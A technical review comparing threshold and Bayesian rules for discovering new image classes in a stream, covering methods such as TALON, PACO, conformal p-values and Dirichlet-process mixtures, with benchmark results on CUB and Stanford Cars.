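A code keeps only the sign of each number and discards its size. *Generate, Refine, and Encode* (2025), which introduced the DiffGRE method, argues that this inevitably degrades the features and proposes clustering the original features instead. Zhang and colleagues object that DiffGRE still reduces the original features to 12 dimensions.

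TALON works without codes or such a reduction. It scales every feature vector z to length 1 and represents each known class c by a prototype μ_c, the mean of its support-set vectors, again scaled to length 1. The similarity of an input to a class is then

s_c = z · μ_c

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold τ, the input joins that class. Otherwise z itself becomes the prototype of a new class. Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.7 for DINO features and 0.75 for CLIP, which correspond to angles of about 46 and 41 degrees.

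The two hyena photographs from the earlier example would now stay together, because a small change in one number barely changes the angle. Variation within a class can still create a duplicate, however, because the prototype of a new class is a single image rather than a mean. Suppose every image of a species lies 36 degrees from the centre of its class, and the images deviate from the centre in unrelated directions. Each image then has a similarity of cos 36°, or 0.81, to the centre, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7 if the species were known. But the similarity between two of the images is only 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.65. If the species is novel, the second image falls below the threshold when compared with the first and opens another class, even though the species is no more varied than a known one.

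Dropping the codes seems to help considerably. With CLIP features, a plain version of TALON with no angular margin and no updating during the stream reached 44.5 per cent on CUB and 47.8 per cent on Stanford Cars. Zhang and colleagues report 35.1 and 36.2 per cent for PHE with CLIP. The two methods also train their networks differently, so the codes may not account for the whole gap.

### Leaving room between the known classes

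A threshold works best when images lie close to their own prototype and the prototypes lie far apart. Ordinary training only requires each image to be closer to its own class than to any other, so classes can still be spread out and lie close to their neighbors. An angular margin makes this requirement stricter. During training, the correct class y gets the score s cos(θ_y + m) and every other class c gets s cos θ_c, where θ is the angle between the image and the direction of the class, s is a scaling factor and m is the margin.

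TALON uses a margin of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. An image 40 degrees from its own class and 48 degrees from the next is already classified correctly. Training adds the margin to the 40 degrees, making it 51, so the image still counts as wrong and the network keeps moving it towards its own class and away from the other.

Wu and colleagues measured the margin's effect on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. The average angle between an image and its own prototype fell from 65 to 36 degrees, while the average angle between prototypes grew from 28 to 74 degrees. An image at the average angle would have failed either of TALON's thresholds and opened a new class without the margin, but it passes with the margin. The wider gaps between known classes also leave room for the prototypes of new ones.

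Accuracy rose much less than one would expect from these angles. The margin raised TALON's accuracy from 44.5 to 45.7 per cent on CUB and from 47.8 to 49.0 per cent on Stanford Cars. In *PACO*, by contrast, removing the angular-margin objective cut accuracy on CUB from 49.7 to 23.7 per cent. The margin may add less in TALON because TALON also trains with a contrastive loss, which already pulls images of the same class together.

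In *PACO*, accuracy on novel cars dropped once the margin exceeded 0.6 radians, so a larger margin isn't always better. The margin also depends only on known classes. It creates space between them, but training doesn't ensure that a novel class will fall in that space.

Zhang and colleagues try to correct this in their method, LTC, by training with artificial novel examples. They blend two images from different known classes, then alter the blend slightly to make the classifier less certain and move the features away from those of known images. An extra loss penalizes real images whose highest similarity to any prototype is below τ + 0.05, and artificial ones whose highest similarity is above τ − 0.05. LTC also adjusts τ during training. In the test stream, it uses the same kind of cosine rule as TALON.

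On Oxford Pets, the artificial examples raised greedy accuracy on novel classes from 54.8 to 62.7 per cent and lowered it on known classes from 95.4 to 92.6. Blends without the further alteration reached 58.5 per cent on novel classes, so blending accounts for nearly half the gain. On Stanford Cars, the whole procedure added only one percentage point for novel classes. Training on artificial examples made from known classes can make the network leave a boundary around those classes, but it can't make the network detect a feature, such as the hartebeest's face, that it didn't learn from any known class.

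In LTC's results, the benefit of dropping binary codes also depends heavily on the features. With DINO features, LTC scored 35.9 per cent to PHE's 36.4 on CUB, and 32.6 to 31.3 on Stanford Cars. With CLIP features, LTC led by 42.5 to 35.1 on CUB and by 49.3 to 36.2 on Stanford Cars. Zhang and colleagues explain that binary codes discard the fine detail in CLIP's features. Keeping the full features helps little if they lack that detail, as DINO's may for car models.

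### How many classes each method opens

*Adaptive Gaussian Expansion for On-the-fly Category Discovery* criticises the hash-based methods for severely overestimating the number of categories. Its method, AGE, separates recognising known classes from discovering new ones and describes classes with Gaussian distributions. AGE still opens two to three times as many classes as there should be.

| Method | Classes on CUB (200 real) | Accuracy on CUB | Classes on Stanford Cars (196 real) | Accuracy on Stanford Cars |
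|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE, 16 bits | 924 | 31.9% | 896 | 27.5% |
| SMILE, 32 bits | 2,146 | 27.3% | 2,953 | 21.9% |
| SMILE, 64 bits | 2,910 | 22.6% | 4,788 | 16.5% |
| PHE, 16 bits | 318 | 37.6% | 709 | 31.8% |
| PHE, 32 bits | 474 | 38.5% | 762 | 31.5% |
| PHE, 64 bits | 493 | 38.1% | 917 | 32.1% |
| AGE | 397 | 46.3% | 633 | 34.8% |
| TALON | 153 | 45.5% | 299 | 53.5% |
| LTC | 210 | 42.5% | 389 | 49.3% |

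The accuracies are strict for every method. Zhang and colleagues list LTC's class counts beside its greedy accuracies, 57.8 and 56.6 per cent, but give strict accuracies for SMILE and PHE, which makes LTC's lead look larger than it is. TALON and LTC also have the advantage of using CLIP features here.

PHE's results on CUB confirm that accuracy is a poor measure of splitting. Going from 16 to 64 bits added 175 classes, while accuracy rose by half a percentage point. The class count can also mislead, because splits and merges can cancel out in the total. LTC produced 210 classes on CUB, close to the true 200, yet it sorted only 37.8 per cent of the novel-class images correctly.

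With almost the same settings, TALON opened too few classes on CUB and 103 too many on Stanford Cars. Its 153 classes on CUB leave at least 47 species without a class of their own. This suggests that a similar threshold can be too loose for birds and too strict for cars. Every method in the table except 16-bit SMILE opened more classes on Stanford Cars than on CUB, although Stanford Cars has slightly fewer real classes. The longer stream in Stanford Cars may explain part of this. Photographs of one car model can also differ in colour and viewing angle, and features that record those differences would split that car model into several classes.

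Two papers give different counts for another method, SynC, which uses class names and a large language model to build its features. *PACO* lists 444 classes on CUB and 484 on Stanford Cars, while *DP-BOA* lists 255 and 447 under the label "Sync-AL". *Language-Assisted Feature Representation and Lightweight Active Learning for On-the-Fly Category Discovery* (Banerjee and Biswas, 2025) presents SynC-AL as an extended version that corrects errors during use through active learning, in which the system asks for the true labels of selected inputs. The two papers therefore seem to have counted different versions, and the lower figures probably reflect access to true labels that the other methods in the table did not have.

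The streams that *PACO* and *DP-BOA* describe contain only images of real classes, so the excess classes in these counts come from splitting birds and cars, not from noise such as fogged lenses or empty frames. TALON's rule has no option to discard an input, so a fogged frame that resembled no prototype would become a new prototype. Adding such frames would hardly change the usual scores, because if each frame opened its own class, the ranking by size would normally remove these classes before the pairing began. To test resistance to noise, researchers would have to add inputs that belong to no class and count how many classes they open.

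## Setting the threshold from data

Someone who sets up a wildlife camera has photographs of lions and hyenas, but none of the species that the classifier should treat as new. So the threshold has to come from the known classes and an assumption about how novel classes differ from them. It also has to suit how often novel inputs arrive.

### Rare classes and false alarms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and a test catches 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The test flags 90 novel inputs and 198 of the 9,900 known ones, so about two flags in three are wrong. In general, if a fraction π of the inputs is novel, d is the fraction of those that the test catches and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong flags is

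f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + dπ)

About two-thirds of the images in the benchmark streams for on-the-fly category discovery are novel, so only about one in 90 of the same test's flags would be wrong there. If 1 per cent of inputs were novel, the test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, with no loss of detection, to reduce wrong flags to one in ten.

Missing a few novel inputs often does less harm than opening a false class, because most new classes recur. Leo and Kalita (2021), in *Incremental Deep Neural Network Learning using Classification Confidence Thresholding*, collect only inputs on which the classifier's confidence is very low, since their networks could learn a new class from a fraction of its examples. They warn that a class opened by mistake early on affects every later round of training. They set the threshold with a formula rather than deriving it from the scores.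 The highest class probability must exceed the average of the others by a factor that grows with the number of classes added and shrinks as the classifier's base accuracy rises.

### One limit for all classes

The nearest non-outlier rule of Bendale and Boult adds a distance limit τ to a nearest-mean classifier. The score of class i for an input x is Z(1 − d(x, μ_i)/τ), where μ_i is the class mean and Z is a positive constant. The rule treats x as unknown if no score is above zero, which means x lies at least τ from every mean.

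To choose τ, they split the training classes into known and validation classes in three ways. Among the values that gave a recall of at least 90 per cent, they took the one with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They avoided plain accuracy because a classifier that rejects everything can score well when many of the test images are unknown. The value stayed the same as they added classes.

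With 500 known and 500 unknown ImageNet categories, the rule improved accuracy by almost 74 per cent over the nearest-mean classifier. But that classifier cannot label an image "unknown", so it gets every unknown image wrong. The comparison shows the benefit of a reject option more than the quality of this τ.

### A threshold that follows the stream

A fixed threshold can go out of date as classes arrive. *Online Open World Recognition* (De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo, 2016) converts a distance d into a confidence, exp(−d/2θ), where θ is a running average of distances to the class means. The threshold is the mean confidence in the correct class over all examples since the last new class. When another class arrives, the threshold resets to zero and the averaging starts again.

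The mean confidence is a strict threshold, because about half of the known inputs fall below it if their confidences are spread evenly around it. The rule also needs the true label after every prediction, which an unattended camera never receives.

A second version divides the feature space into balls and keeps a threshold for each. Because an average over few examples is unreliable, it adds a safety term, √(ln(1/δ)/(2t)), where t is the number of examples and δ is 1/(t × number of classes). With ten classes, the term is 0.48 after ten examples and 0.07 after a thousand, on a confidence scale from 0 to 1. The classifier therefore rejects many more inputs in regions with little data.

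On streams from ImageNet and Places-2, a collection of scene photographs, both versions beat counterparts that stopped updating their distance measure early on. However, De Rosa and colleagues found that the version with one global threshold had almost the same average confidence for known and unknown images, which left hardly any room for a threshold that could separate them. The two averages were well apart in the version with balls.

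### One limit per class

*Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2020) gives each class c its own maximum distance Δ_c. The method labels an input unknown if it lies outside every class's limit. It learns each limit by reducing two kinds of error: members of the class that fall outside the limit and non-members that fall inside it. It measures these errors on examples held out from the feature network's training.

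One experiment compared four ways of setting the limits, using the same features from photographs of household objects. DeepNNO, an earlier neural-network version of the nearest non-outlier rule, moves a single threshold up or down after each prediction, depending on whether it was right. The column for known images includes only those that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly.

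| Source of the limits | Known images rejected | Unknown images rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNNO's rule | 84.4% | 98.8% | 14.4 |
| Per class, from training images | 83.0% | 98.6% | 15.6 |
| One shared limit, from held-out images | 4.4% | 26.9% | 22.6 |
| Per class, from held-out images | 27.4% | 65.2% | 37.8 |

Limits set from training images failed because a network places the images it was trained on unusually close to their class means. Unseen images of the same classes lie further out, so the limits exclude them.

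The gain from separate limits is harder to judge. A shared limit strict enough to reject 27.4 per cent of the known images would also reject more than 26.9 per cent of the unknown ones, so part of the 15-point gain may come only from accepting more of one error to get fewer of the other. Even the limits in the best row would work badly for rare classes. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were novel, they would flag about 65 of those along with about 2,700 known ones.

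### Fitting the edge of a class

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, use it to estimate where a class ends. For each training example x_i, they take the nearest examples of other classes and halve the distances, since a boundary between two examples would run through the midpoint. The theory allows only a few shapes for the distribution of extreme values. Because distances can't fall below zero, the smallest half-distances follow a Weibull distribution if there are enough of them. Its fitted scale λ_i and shape κ_i give the probability that a new input x′ belongs with x_i:

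Ψ = exp(−(‖x_i − x′‖/λ_i)^κ_i)

With a scale of 2 and a shape of 3, the probability is 0.88 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.03 at distance 3. The probability for each class is the highest one given by any of its examples, and the input is treated as unknown if no class reaches a cut-off δ.

The limits adapt to each part of the feature space, but they depend on which other classes are known. If the camera's classifier was trained on wildebeest but no other antelope, the nearest examples of another class may be far away. The wildebeest class then gets a wide margin, and a hartebeest can fall well inside it. *Extreme value theory* does not determine δ, which Rudd and colleagues choose by leaving out some of the training classes.

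They describe the method as accurate and efficient on an ImageNet benchmark compared with other classifiers using the same features. Averaging over several examples per class, instead of taking the best one, added only 1 to 2 per cent to accuracy. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) discusses limitations of the approach and proposes two alternatives, the GPD and GEV classifiers.

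### Hiding each known class in turn

Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, start from SHELS, a neural network that adds classes as it detects them. SHELS sets each class's threshold at μ − σ, the mean similarity of that class's training examples minus one standard deviation. They replace this threshold with μ − ησ and search for the best η.

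The search hides one known class, trains a network on the others and finds the η that best separates them from the hidden class. It repeats this for every known class and averages the resulting η values. Later, when the system detects a real new class and receives labelled examples of it, it works out which η would have been best and includes that value in the average.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the search raised total accuracy (the average of accuracy on known and novel digits) from 91.4 to 91.8 per cent with five known digits, from 68.0 to 76.8 per cent with six, and from 50.9 to 57.7 per cent with seven. These are averages over ten runs, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

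With five known digits, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 92.8 per cent on known digits and fell from 96.8 to 90.8 per cent on novel ones. This is the opposite of the researchers' summary, which describes better detection of novel classes and slightly lower accuracy on known ones. The average η was 1.56. If similarities follow a bell curve, moving the threshold from 1 to 1.56 standard deviations below the mean cuts the share of known inputs rejected from 16 to 6 per cent, which is close to the observed change.

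### Conformal p-values

None of these rules guarantees a particular false-alarm rate. Conformal p-values do, under one assumption. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside n calibration examples that played no part in training. Any model can supply the score s, with lower scores for less typical inputs. The p-value of an input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score of at most s(x)) / (n + 1)

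If 9 of 999 calibration images score no higher than the new frame, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. For an input from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the probability that p ≤ t is at most t. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.02 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 2 per cent, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one, which may be unrepresentative. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a given calibration set with a probability the user chooses, though they sometimes detect fewer outliers. Neither kind guarantees a detection rate, since a hartebeest with the feature vector of a wildebeest gets an ordinary p-value. A fogged frame gets a tiny p-value because, like a new species, it is unlike the calibration images.

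The assumption is that the calibration examples and the known inputs in the stream are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Camera images easily violate this assumption. Frames in a burst show the same animal, and if scores fall after dark, false alarms can far exceed 2 per cent. The calibration images also cover only the original classes. After the system opens a class for aardvarks, later aardvarks still look like outliers, so the system must either compare inputs with the new class first or recalibrate.

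Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, make a different assumption, that the whole sequence is exchangeable, new classes included. The number of classes seen exactly once then indicates how often new ones appear. For the hypothesis that the next label is new, their simplest p-value is

(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

where M₁ is the number of labels that occur once among n examples. If 9 species occur once in 1,000 labelled frames, the value is about 0.01. The closely related Good–Turing estimate, M₁/n, puts the chance of a new species at 0.9 per cent. This gives the camera's owner an estimate of the base rate before any novel animal appears.

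The formula works only if the labelled frames come from the same process as the stream. The CUB support set does not, because researchers chose which species to leave out. If every species in the set appears at least twice, the formula gives 1/1,499, even though most of the stream is novel.

Xie and colleagues also show that ordinary conformal prediction, which returns a set of likely labels, can miss the true label far more often than intended when it ignores new classes. In one model where the next label is new half the time, sets that should contain the true label 90 per cent of the time contain it at most 50 per cent of the time.

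### Controlling false discoveries

In the opening example, two in three flags are wrong even at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of known inputs among those flagged. To keep this rate below α in a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure controls the false discovery rate on average with conformal p-values, even though these p-values all depend on the same calibration set. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) builds on this result with a localised p-value that is also valid for finite samples.

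Detecting rare classes requires a large calibration set. With 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For a batch of 10,000 and α = 0.1, the procedure can then flag inputs only if at least 100 of them score lower than every calibration image. With 9,999 calibration images, that minimum falls to ten.

The procedure also needs the whole batch at once, but inputs in a stream must be judged as they arrive. Online methods set the level of each test from the results so far. In alpha-investing (Foster and Stine, 2008, cited in *Online selective conformal inference*, 2025), the system starts with an allowance for error. Each test uses part of it, and each flag restores some. A long run of ordinary frames drains the allowance, so the test may be much stricter for an aardvark in frame 5,000 than for one in frame 50. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications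 to Conformal Selection* (2025) cites later methods, including SAFFRON, ADDIS and one with a decaying memory.

Many testing procedures assume independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. Bates and colleagues calculate that this dependence raises the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, from the intended 5 per cent to 20.5 per cent when the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set. Their stricter p-values avoid the problem because they are independent once the calibration set is fixed.

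Even perfect control of false discoveries would not control the number of spurious classes. Suppose a classifier flags 100 inputs as novel and 10 of them are not. If the 90 novel inputs all show aardvarks, they can form a single class, while each of the other 10 may open its own class, which would make 10 of the 11 new classes spurious.

### PACO's chain of thresholds

*PACO* uses a chain of thresholds, all set from the support set before the stream begins. It argues that a single threshold cannot handle on-the-fly discovery, because each input may belong to a known class, a class opened earlier or a new one.

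The method first routes each input using its highest similarity to any known class and that similarity's lead over the second highest. If the lead is at least τ_hi, the input joins the best-matching known class. If the highest similarity is below τ_lo, only classes opened during the stream are candidates. In all other cases, every class is a candidate.

If routing has not already sent the input to the known classes, the method applies the birth threshold, τ_birth. The input joins an existing class if its best similarity among the competing classes is high enough. The formula compares that similarity with a uniform background, but the background is constant under the default settings, so the test is equivalent to a cosine threshold like TALON's.

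An input that fails gets one more chance to attach to a class from the stream. For each such class k, the method computes

a_k = log n_k + κ_k(μ_k · u) − log p₀

where u is the input's feature vector, n_k is the number of members, μ_k is their mean direction, κ_k measures how tightly they cluster and p₀ is the background. Large, compact classes therefore attract inputs more strongly. If the best score reaches τ_create, the input attaches to that class. Otherwise it opens a new one.

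Routing has a weakness similar to one Bendale and Boult found in probabilities that depend only on differences between distances. Suppose τ_hi is 0.3 and an aardvark has a similarity of 0.45 to the hyena class and 0.10 to the next class. Its lead of 0.35 exceeds τ_hi, so routing sends it to the known classes, where it is labeled a hyena without being checked against the birth threshold.

### Calibration by hiding known classes

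To set τ_hi, *PACO* measures the lead of each support image twice, once with all known classes present and once with its true class hidden. A hyena image might have similarities of 0.80 to its own class, 0.45 to the lion class and 0.40 to the buffalo class. Its lead is normally 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, and it falls to 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 when the hyena class is hidden. *PACO* then chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of normal leads at or above the threshold and the share of hidden-class leads below it.

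The birth threshold comes from the same comparison but uses the highest similarity instead of the lead. The method then lowers this threshold by the spread of normal scores to avoid splitting known classes. The lower routing threshold, τ_lo, is one standard deviation below the lowest of the support images' top similarities and can't exceed τ_hi.

To set τ_create, the method replays the support images in random order as if every class were new. The first image of each class should open a class and all later ones should attach to that class, so the method chooses a threshold that separates the scores of these two groups. On Stanford Cars, the whole calibration took about 13 seconds.

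Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight, so the resulting threshold is the same whether 1 per cent or two-thirds of the stream is novel. The calibration also uses images the feature network was trained on, a practice that did badly in the household-object comparison. Lowering the birth threshold may offset some of that bias.

### An update that can only discourage new classes

During the stream, *PACO* adjusts the birth threshold using new classes that have become large enough. For CUB, this means about four members. It computes a reference value from how compact these classes are and blends it with the original threshold:

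τ_birth(t) = min{τ_sup, (1 − η)τ_sup + ητ_bank}

Here τ_sup is the threshold from the support set, τ_bank is the reference value, and the weight η rises towards 1 as the new classes grow. Because of the minimum, the threshold can fall below its starting value but never rise above it. A lower threshold lets more inputs join existing classes, so the update can only make new classes open less often. If the original threshold was too low and already merges novel species into known ones, the update can't raise it.

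It can also come too late to prevent splitting. On Stanford Cars, the system started with 98 classes and held 278 after the first tenth of the stream, or about 614 images. It had already opened 180 classes for at most 98 novel car models. The rest of the stream added only 89. The method never revisits an assignment, so early mistakes stay in place and influence later ones.

### What the thresholds contribute

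*PACO* finished with 194 classes on CUB, which has 200, and 367 on Stanford Cars, which has 196. AGE, with the same kind of DINO features, opened far more classes on both datasets and had lower strict accuracy. PACO's strict accuracy was 49.7 per cent on CUB and 49.9 per cent on Stanford Cars. On novel classes alone, it was only 39.0 per cent on Stanford Cars and 41.0 per cent on CUB, even though the number of classes on CUB was nearly correct.

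The researchers removed one component at a time to measure what each adds.

| Version | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Without the angular margin in training | 23.7% | 14.6% |
| Without hidden-class exercises in training | 47.0% | 47.2% |
| Without choosing the better of two reference vectors for known classes | 48.0% | 47.3% |
| Without routing | 46.6% | 47.1% |
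| Without the online update of the birth threshold | 47.1% | 47.4% |

Removing routing or the online update lowers the score by about 3 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs of the full method. Removing the angular margin lowers it far more, especially on Stanford Cars. The thresholds help only when the features already separate the classes well.

An experiment with older methods suggests the same. It kept the features of AGE and of a 12-bit version of PHE and replaced only their decision rules with calibrated thresholds. AGE's overall accuracy rose by 0.4 points on CUB and 1.3 on Stanford Cars, and PHE's rose by 2.7 and 2.9. PACO leads AGE by 15 points on Stanford Cars, so most of that lead probably comes from PACO's features, or from how well the thresholds suit them. PHE's gains were also larger on known classes (4.8 points on both datasets) than on novel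 ones (1.3 on CUB and 1.1 on Stanford Cars). The comparison gives accuracies but no class counts, so it doesn't show whether the new thresholds reduced splitting.

### Hidden classes as substitutes for novel ones

The nearest non-outlier rule, the Extreme Value Machine, the search for η and PACO all treat some known classes as if they were novel. This works if the next novel class is about as far from the known classes as those classes are from one another.

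Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez test this directly by comparing their own η with one computed by "cheating", using examples of the actual new class. The table shows both values for MNIST and the accuracy on novel digits with each.

| Known digits | η from hidden classes | η from the actual new class | Novel accuracy, hidden | Novel accuracy, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 90.8% | 93.6% |
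| 6 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 67.8% | 85.5% |
| 7 | 1.36 | 0.59 | 39.4% | 66.2% |

With five known digits, the η set from the hidden classes was almost exactly right. As the system added digits, the threshold set this way became increasingly lenient, and the system accepted many novel digits as known. The network also got worse at telling digits apart, since even the η set from the actual new class detected fewer novel digits. All ten classes are handwritten digits, so the mismatch could be larger for a camera that encounters a completely different kind of animal.

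The thresholds also depend on how a method hides a class. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez train a new network without the class. *PACO* only removes it from the comparison, after training has already pushed its images together and away from those of other classes. A truly novel species has had no such training, so it may lie closer to a known class than any hidden class did, which would make the birth threshold too low and cause false merges. Its images may also be more scattered, which would make the create threshold too high and split the species. The excess classes on Stanford Cars fit the second prediction, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

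Averaging the threshold over hidden classes can conceal how much it varies between them. Suppose the best similarity threshold is 0.8 when the buffalo, which resembles the wildebeest, is hidden, and 0.5 when the lion is hidden. The average, 0.65, would let a new antelope into the wildebeest class, and would still reject more known animals than is necessary to detect a distinctive new species. Reporting the threshold for each hidden class would show how much the result depends on which species appears next.

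## Weighing evidence for a new class against evidence for the old ones

A threshold rule opens a class when an input fits every existing class badly. It ignores how well a new class would explain the input and how often new classes turn up. A hyena photographed from an odd angle may fit the hyena class badly, yet "hyena" can still be a better explanation than "unknown species". The alternative is to treat "new class" as a hypothesis with a probability of its own. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing an input x is proportional to

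(prior probability of the hypothesis) × (density of x if the hypothesis is true)

and the system picks the hypothesis with the largest product.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The first factor requires a prior probability for classes that nobody has seen yet. Suppose there are K possible classes, and each starts with a small imaginary count of α/K. If n_k of the N inputs so far belong to class k, the next input belongs to it with probability (n_k + α/K)/(N + α). Now let K grow without limit. The imaginary count of any single class vanishes, which leaves

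P(class k) = n_k / (N + α)
P(new class) = α / (N + α)

The prior odds of an existing class against a new one are therefore n_k to α. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after a metaphor in which each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to the concentration parameter α. With α = 1, a stream of 1,000 inputs contains about 7 classes on average, and with α = 10 about 47. A model that combines this prior with a density for each class is a Dirichlet-process mixture.

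The prior favours large classes, which makes sense only if the counts reflect how common the classes are. A camera's owner may have collected 1,000 labelled images of lions and 20 of hyenas because lions are easier to find. In *Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes*, Dundar, Akova and colleagues (2012) faced this problem with bacteria samples and set every labelled class's count to 1. They also point out that the chance of a new class falls towards zero as N grows, and suggest the Pitman–Yor process, a generalisation with more control over how fast it falls.

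### One known class on a line

Suppose that each input is a single number, and that the one known class has mean 0, variance 1 and 100 members. New classes also have variance 1, but their means are spread around 0 with variance 100. An input from an unknown new class therefore has mean 0 and variance 101. Writing N(x; m, v) for the normal density with mean m and variance v, the system opens a class when

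α × N(x; 0, 101) > 100 × N(x; 0, 1)

Taking logarithms turns this into

x² > 2.02 × (ln(100/α) + ½ ln 101)

For α = 1, the boundary lies at 3.74 on either side of zero. An input at 3 has a density of 0.0044 under the known class and 0.038 under a new one, so the densities alone favour a new class by almost 9 to 1. The prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the known class outweigh this, and the input joins the known class. At 5, the odds favour a new class by more than 200 to 1, including the prior.

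Reducing α to 10⁻⁹, a billionfold change in the prior, only doubles the boundary's distance, from 3.74 to 7.47, because the normal density falls so steeply. But the wider boundary also raises the share of inputs from new classes that fall inside it and merge with the known class, from about 29 per cent to about 54 per cent.

The boundary also moves outward as the class grows. With α = 1 and the same variance, it would lie at 4.82 for a class of 10,000 members. A rare species that resembles a common one is therefore especially likely to be assigned to the common one's class.

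### Anderson's model of human categories

The psychologist John Anderson arrived at the same prior by asking how a rational person would group objects. He set out the model in 1990, the year he and Matessa published *A Rational Analysis of Categorization*. Its main parameter is the coupling probability c, the prior chance that two objects belong together. An existing class with n_k members gets a weight of c × n_k, and a new class gets 1 − c. Dividing both by c gives the Chinese restaurant odds with α = (1 − c)/c, so c = 0.3 corresponds to α = 2.33. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, credit Neal with first noting the equivalence, in 1998.

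Anderson treated a label as another feature an object might have, so the model can group objects with or without labels. In one classic experiment, people learned to sort six items described by binary features and then rated unfamiliar ones. With c = 0.3, the model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.87. This is evidence about how people group things, but not about whether those groups match real classes. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents another theory that accounts for classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's.

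### How a distance threshold returns

Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, showed that a plain distance threshold is a limiting case of this comparison. They let σ be the variance within every class and ρ the variance of the class means, and tied the concentration to them, for inputs with d features, by

α = (1 + ρ/σ)^(d/2) × exp(−λ/2σ)

where λ is a constant. Substituting this into the one-dimensional example gives the boundary

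x² = (1 + σ/ρ)(λ + 2σ ln n)

where n is the size of the known class. As σ shrinks to zero, both corrections vanish and only x² = λ remains. With λ = 4.62, which corresponds to α = 1 when σ = 1, the boundary moves from 3.74 to 2.35 at σ = 0.1 and to 2.15 in the limit. Class size no longer matters. The concentration has to shrink along with σ, since otherwise the classes would become so tight that almost every input looked new.

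The resulting algorithm, DP-means, starts with all the data in one class. It goes through the points repeatedly, assigning each to the class with the nearest mean, or to a new class if the squared distance to that mean exceeds λ. After each pass, it recomputes the means. Kulis and Jordan prove that these steps never increase the sum of squared distances plus λ times the number of classes. Adding a class lowers this total only if it reduces the sum of squared distances by more than λ.

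Cosine thresholds fit the same pattern. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so the threshold of 0.7 that Wu and colleagues use with DINO features corresponds to λ = 0.6. Using a single threshold amounts to assuming that all classes have the same spread, that this spread is equal in every direction, and that class sizes carry no information.

### A prior estimated from the known classes

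In practice, nobody knows in advance how new classes are distributed. Dundar and colleagues estimated this from the known classes, and *DP-BOA* applies the same idea to learned feature vectors of 768 numbers. It describes each class by a mean and a full covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. This allows a class to be an ellipsoid, longer in some directions than in others.

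A prior distribution, the normal-inverse-Wishart, describes which means and covariances are plausible for a class. The method derives most of it from the support set:

- The mean of all support-set vectors becomes the centre of the prior.
- The average covariance within the known classes becomes the expected covariance of a new one.
- A number κ₀ compares the spread within classes with the spread of the class means. On CUB it is about 0.02, which means that class means vary about 50 times as much as members vary around their own mean. The one-dimensional example has κ₀ = 0.01.
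- A number n₀ sets how strongly the prior holds to the expected covariance. It is half the average number of support images per class, up to a maximum of 50, which gives about 7 for CUB.

The pooling matters because each CUB class has only about 15 support images, far too few to estimate a 768 × 768 covariance matrix. But the feature network was also trained on these images, so they may lie unusually close to their class means, as in Fontanel and colleagues' experiment. The estimated spread would then be too small for new photographs.

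Because the true mean and covariance of a class are uncertain, the method averages over all their plausible values. This gives a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom are n₀ + 2 + n_k, and the tails grow lighter as this number rises, so unusual inputs are more probable under a class with few members than under a normal curve. With 9 degrees of freedom, a one-dimensional input five units from the centre is about 340 times as probable as under a normal curve of the same scale.

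If t_k is the predictive density for class k and t₀ the one for a class with no members yet, the method opens a class when

α × t₀(x) > the largest n_k × t_k(x)

with α fixed at 10⁻⁹. As a statement of belief, this value would be absurd. It implies a chance of roughly one in a billion that the CUB stream contains any new species, when half of its species are new. In practice α is a tuning constant, and a weak one. Its natural logarithm is −20.7, while a difference of only 0.05 in log density per feature would add up to 38 over 768 features. Varying α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² changed overall accuracy by about 3 points at most on the three datasets tested.

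### Where DP-BOA leads and where it does not

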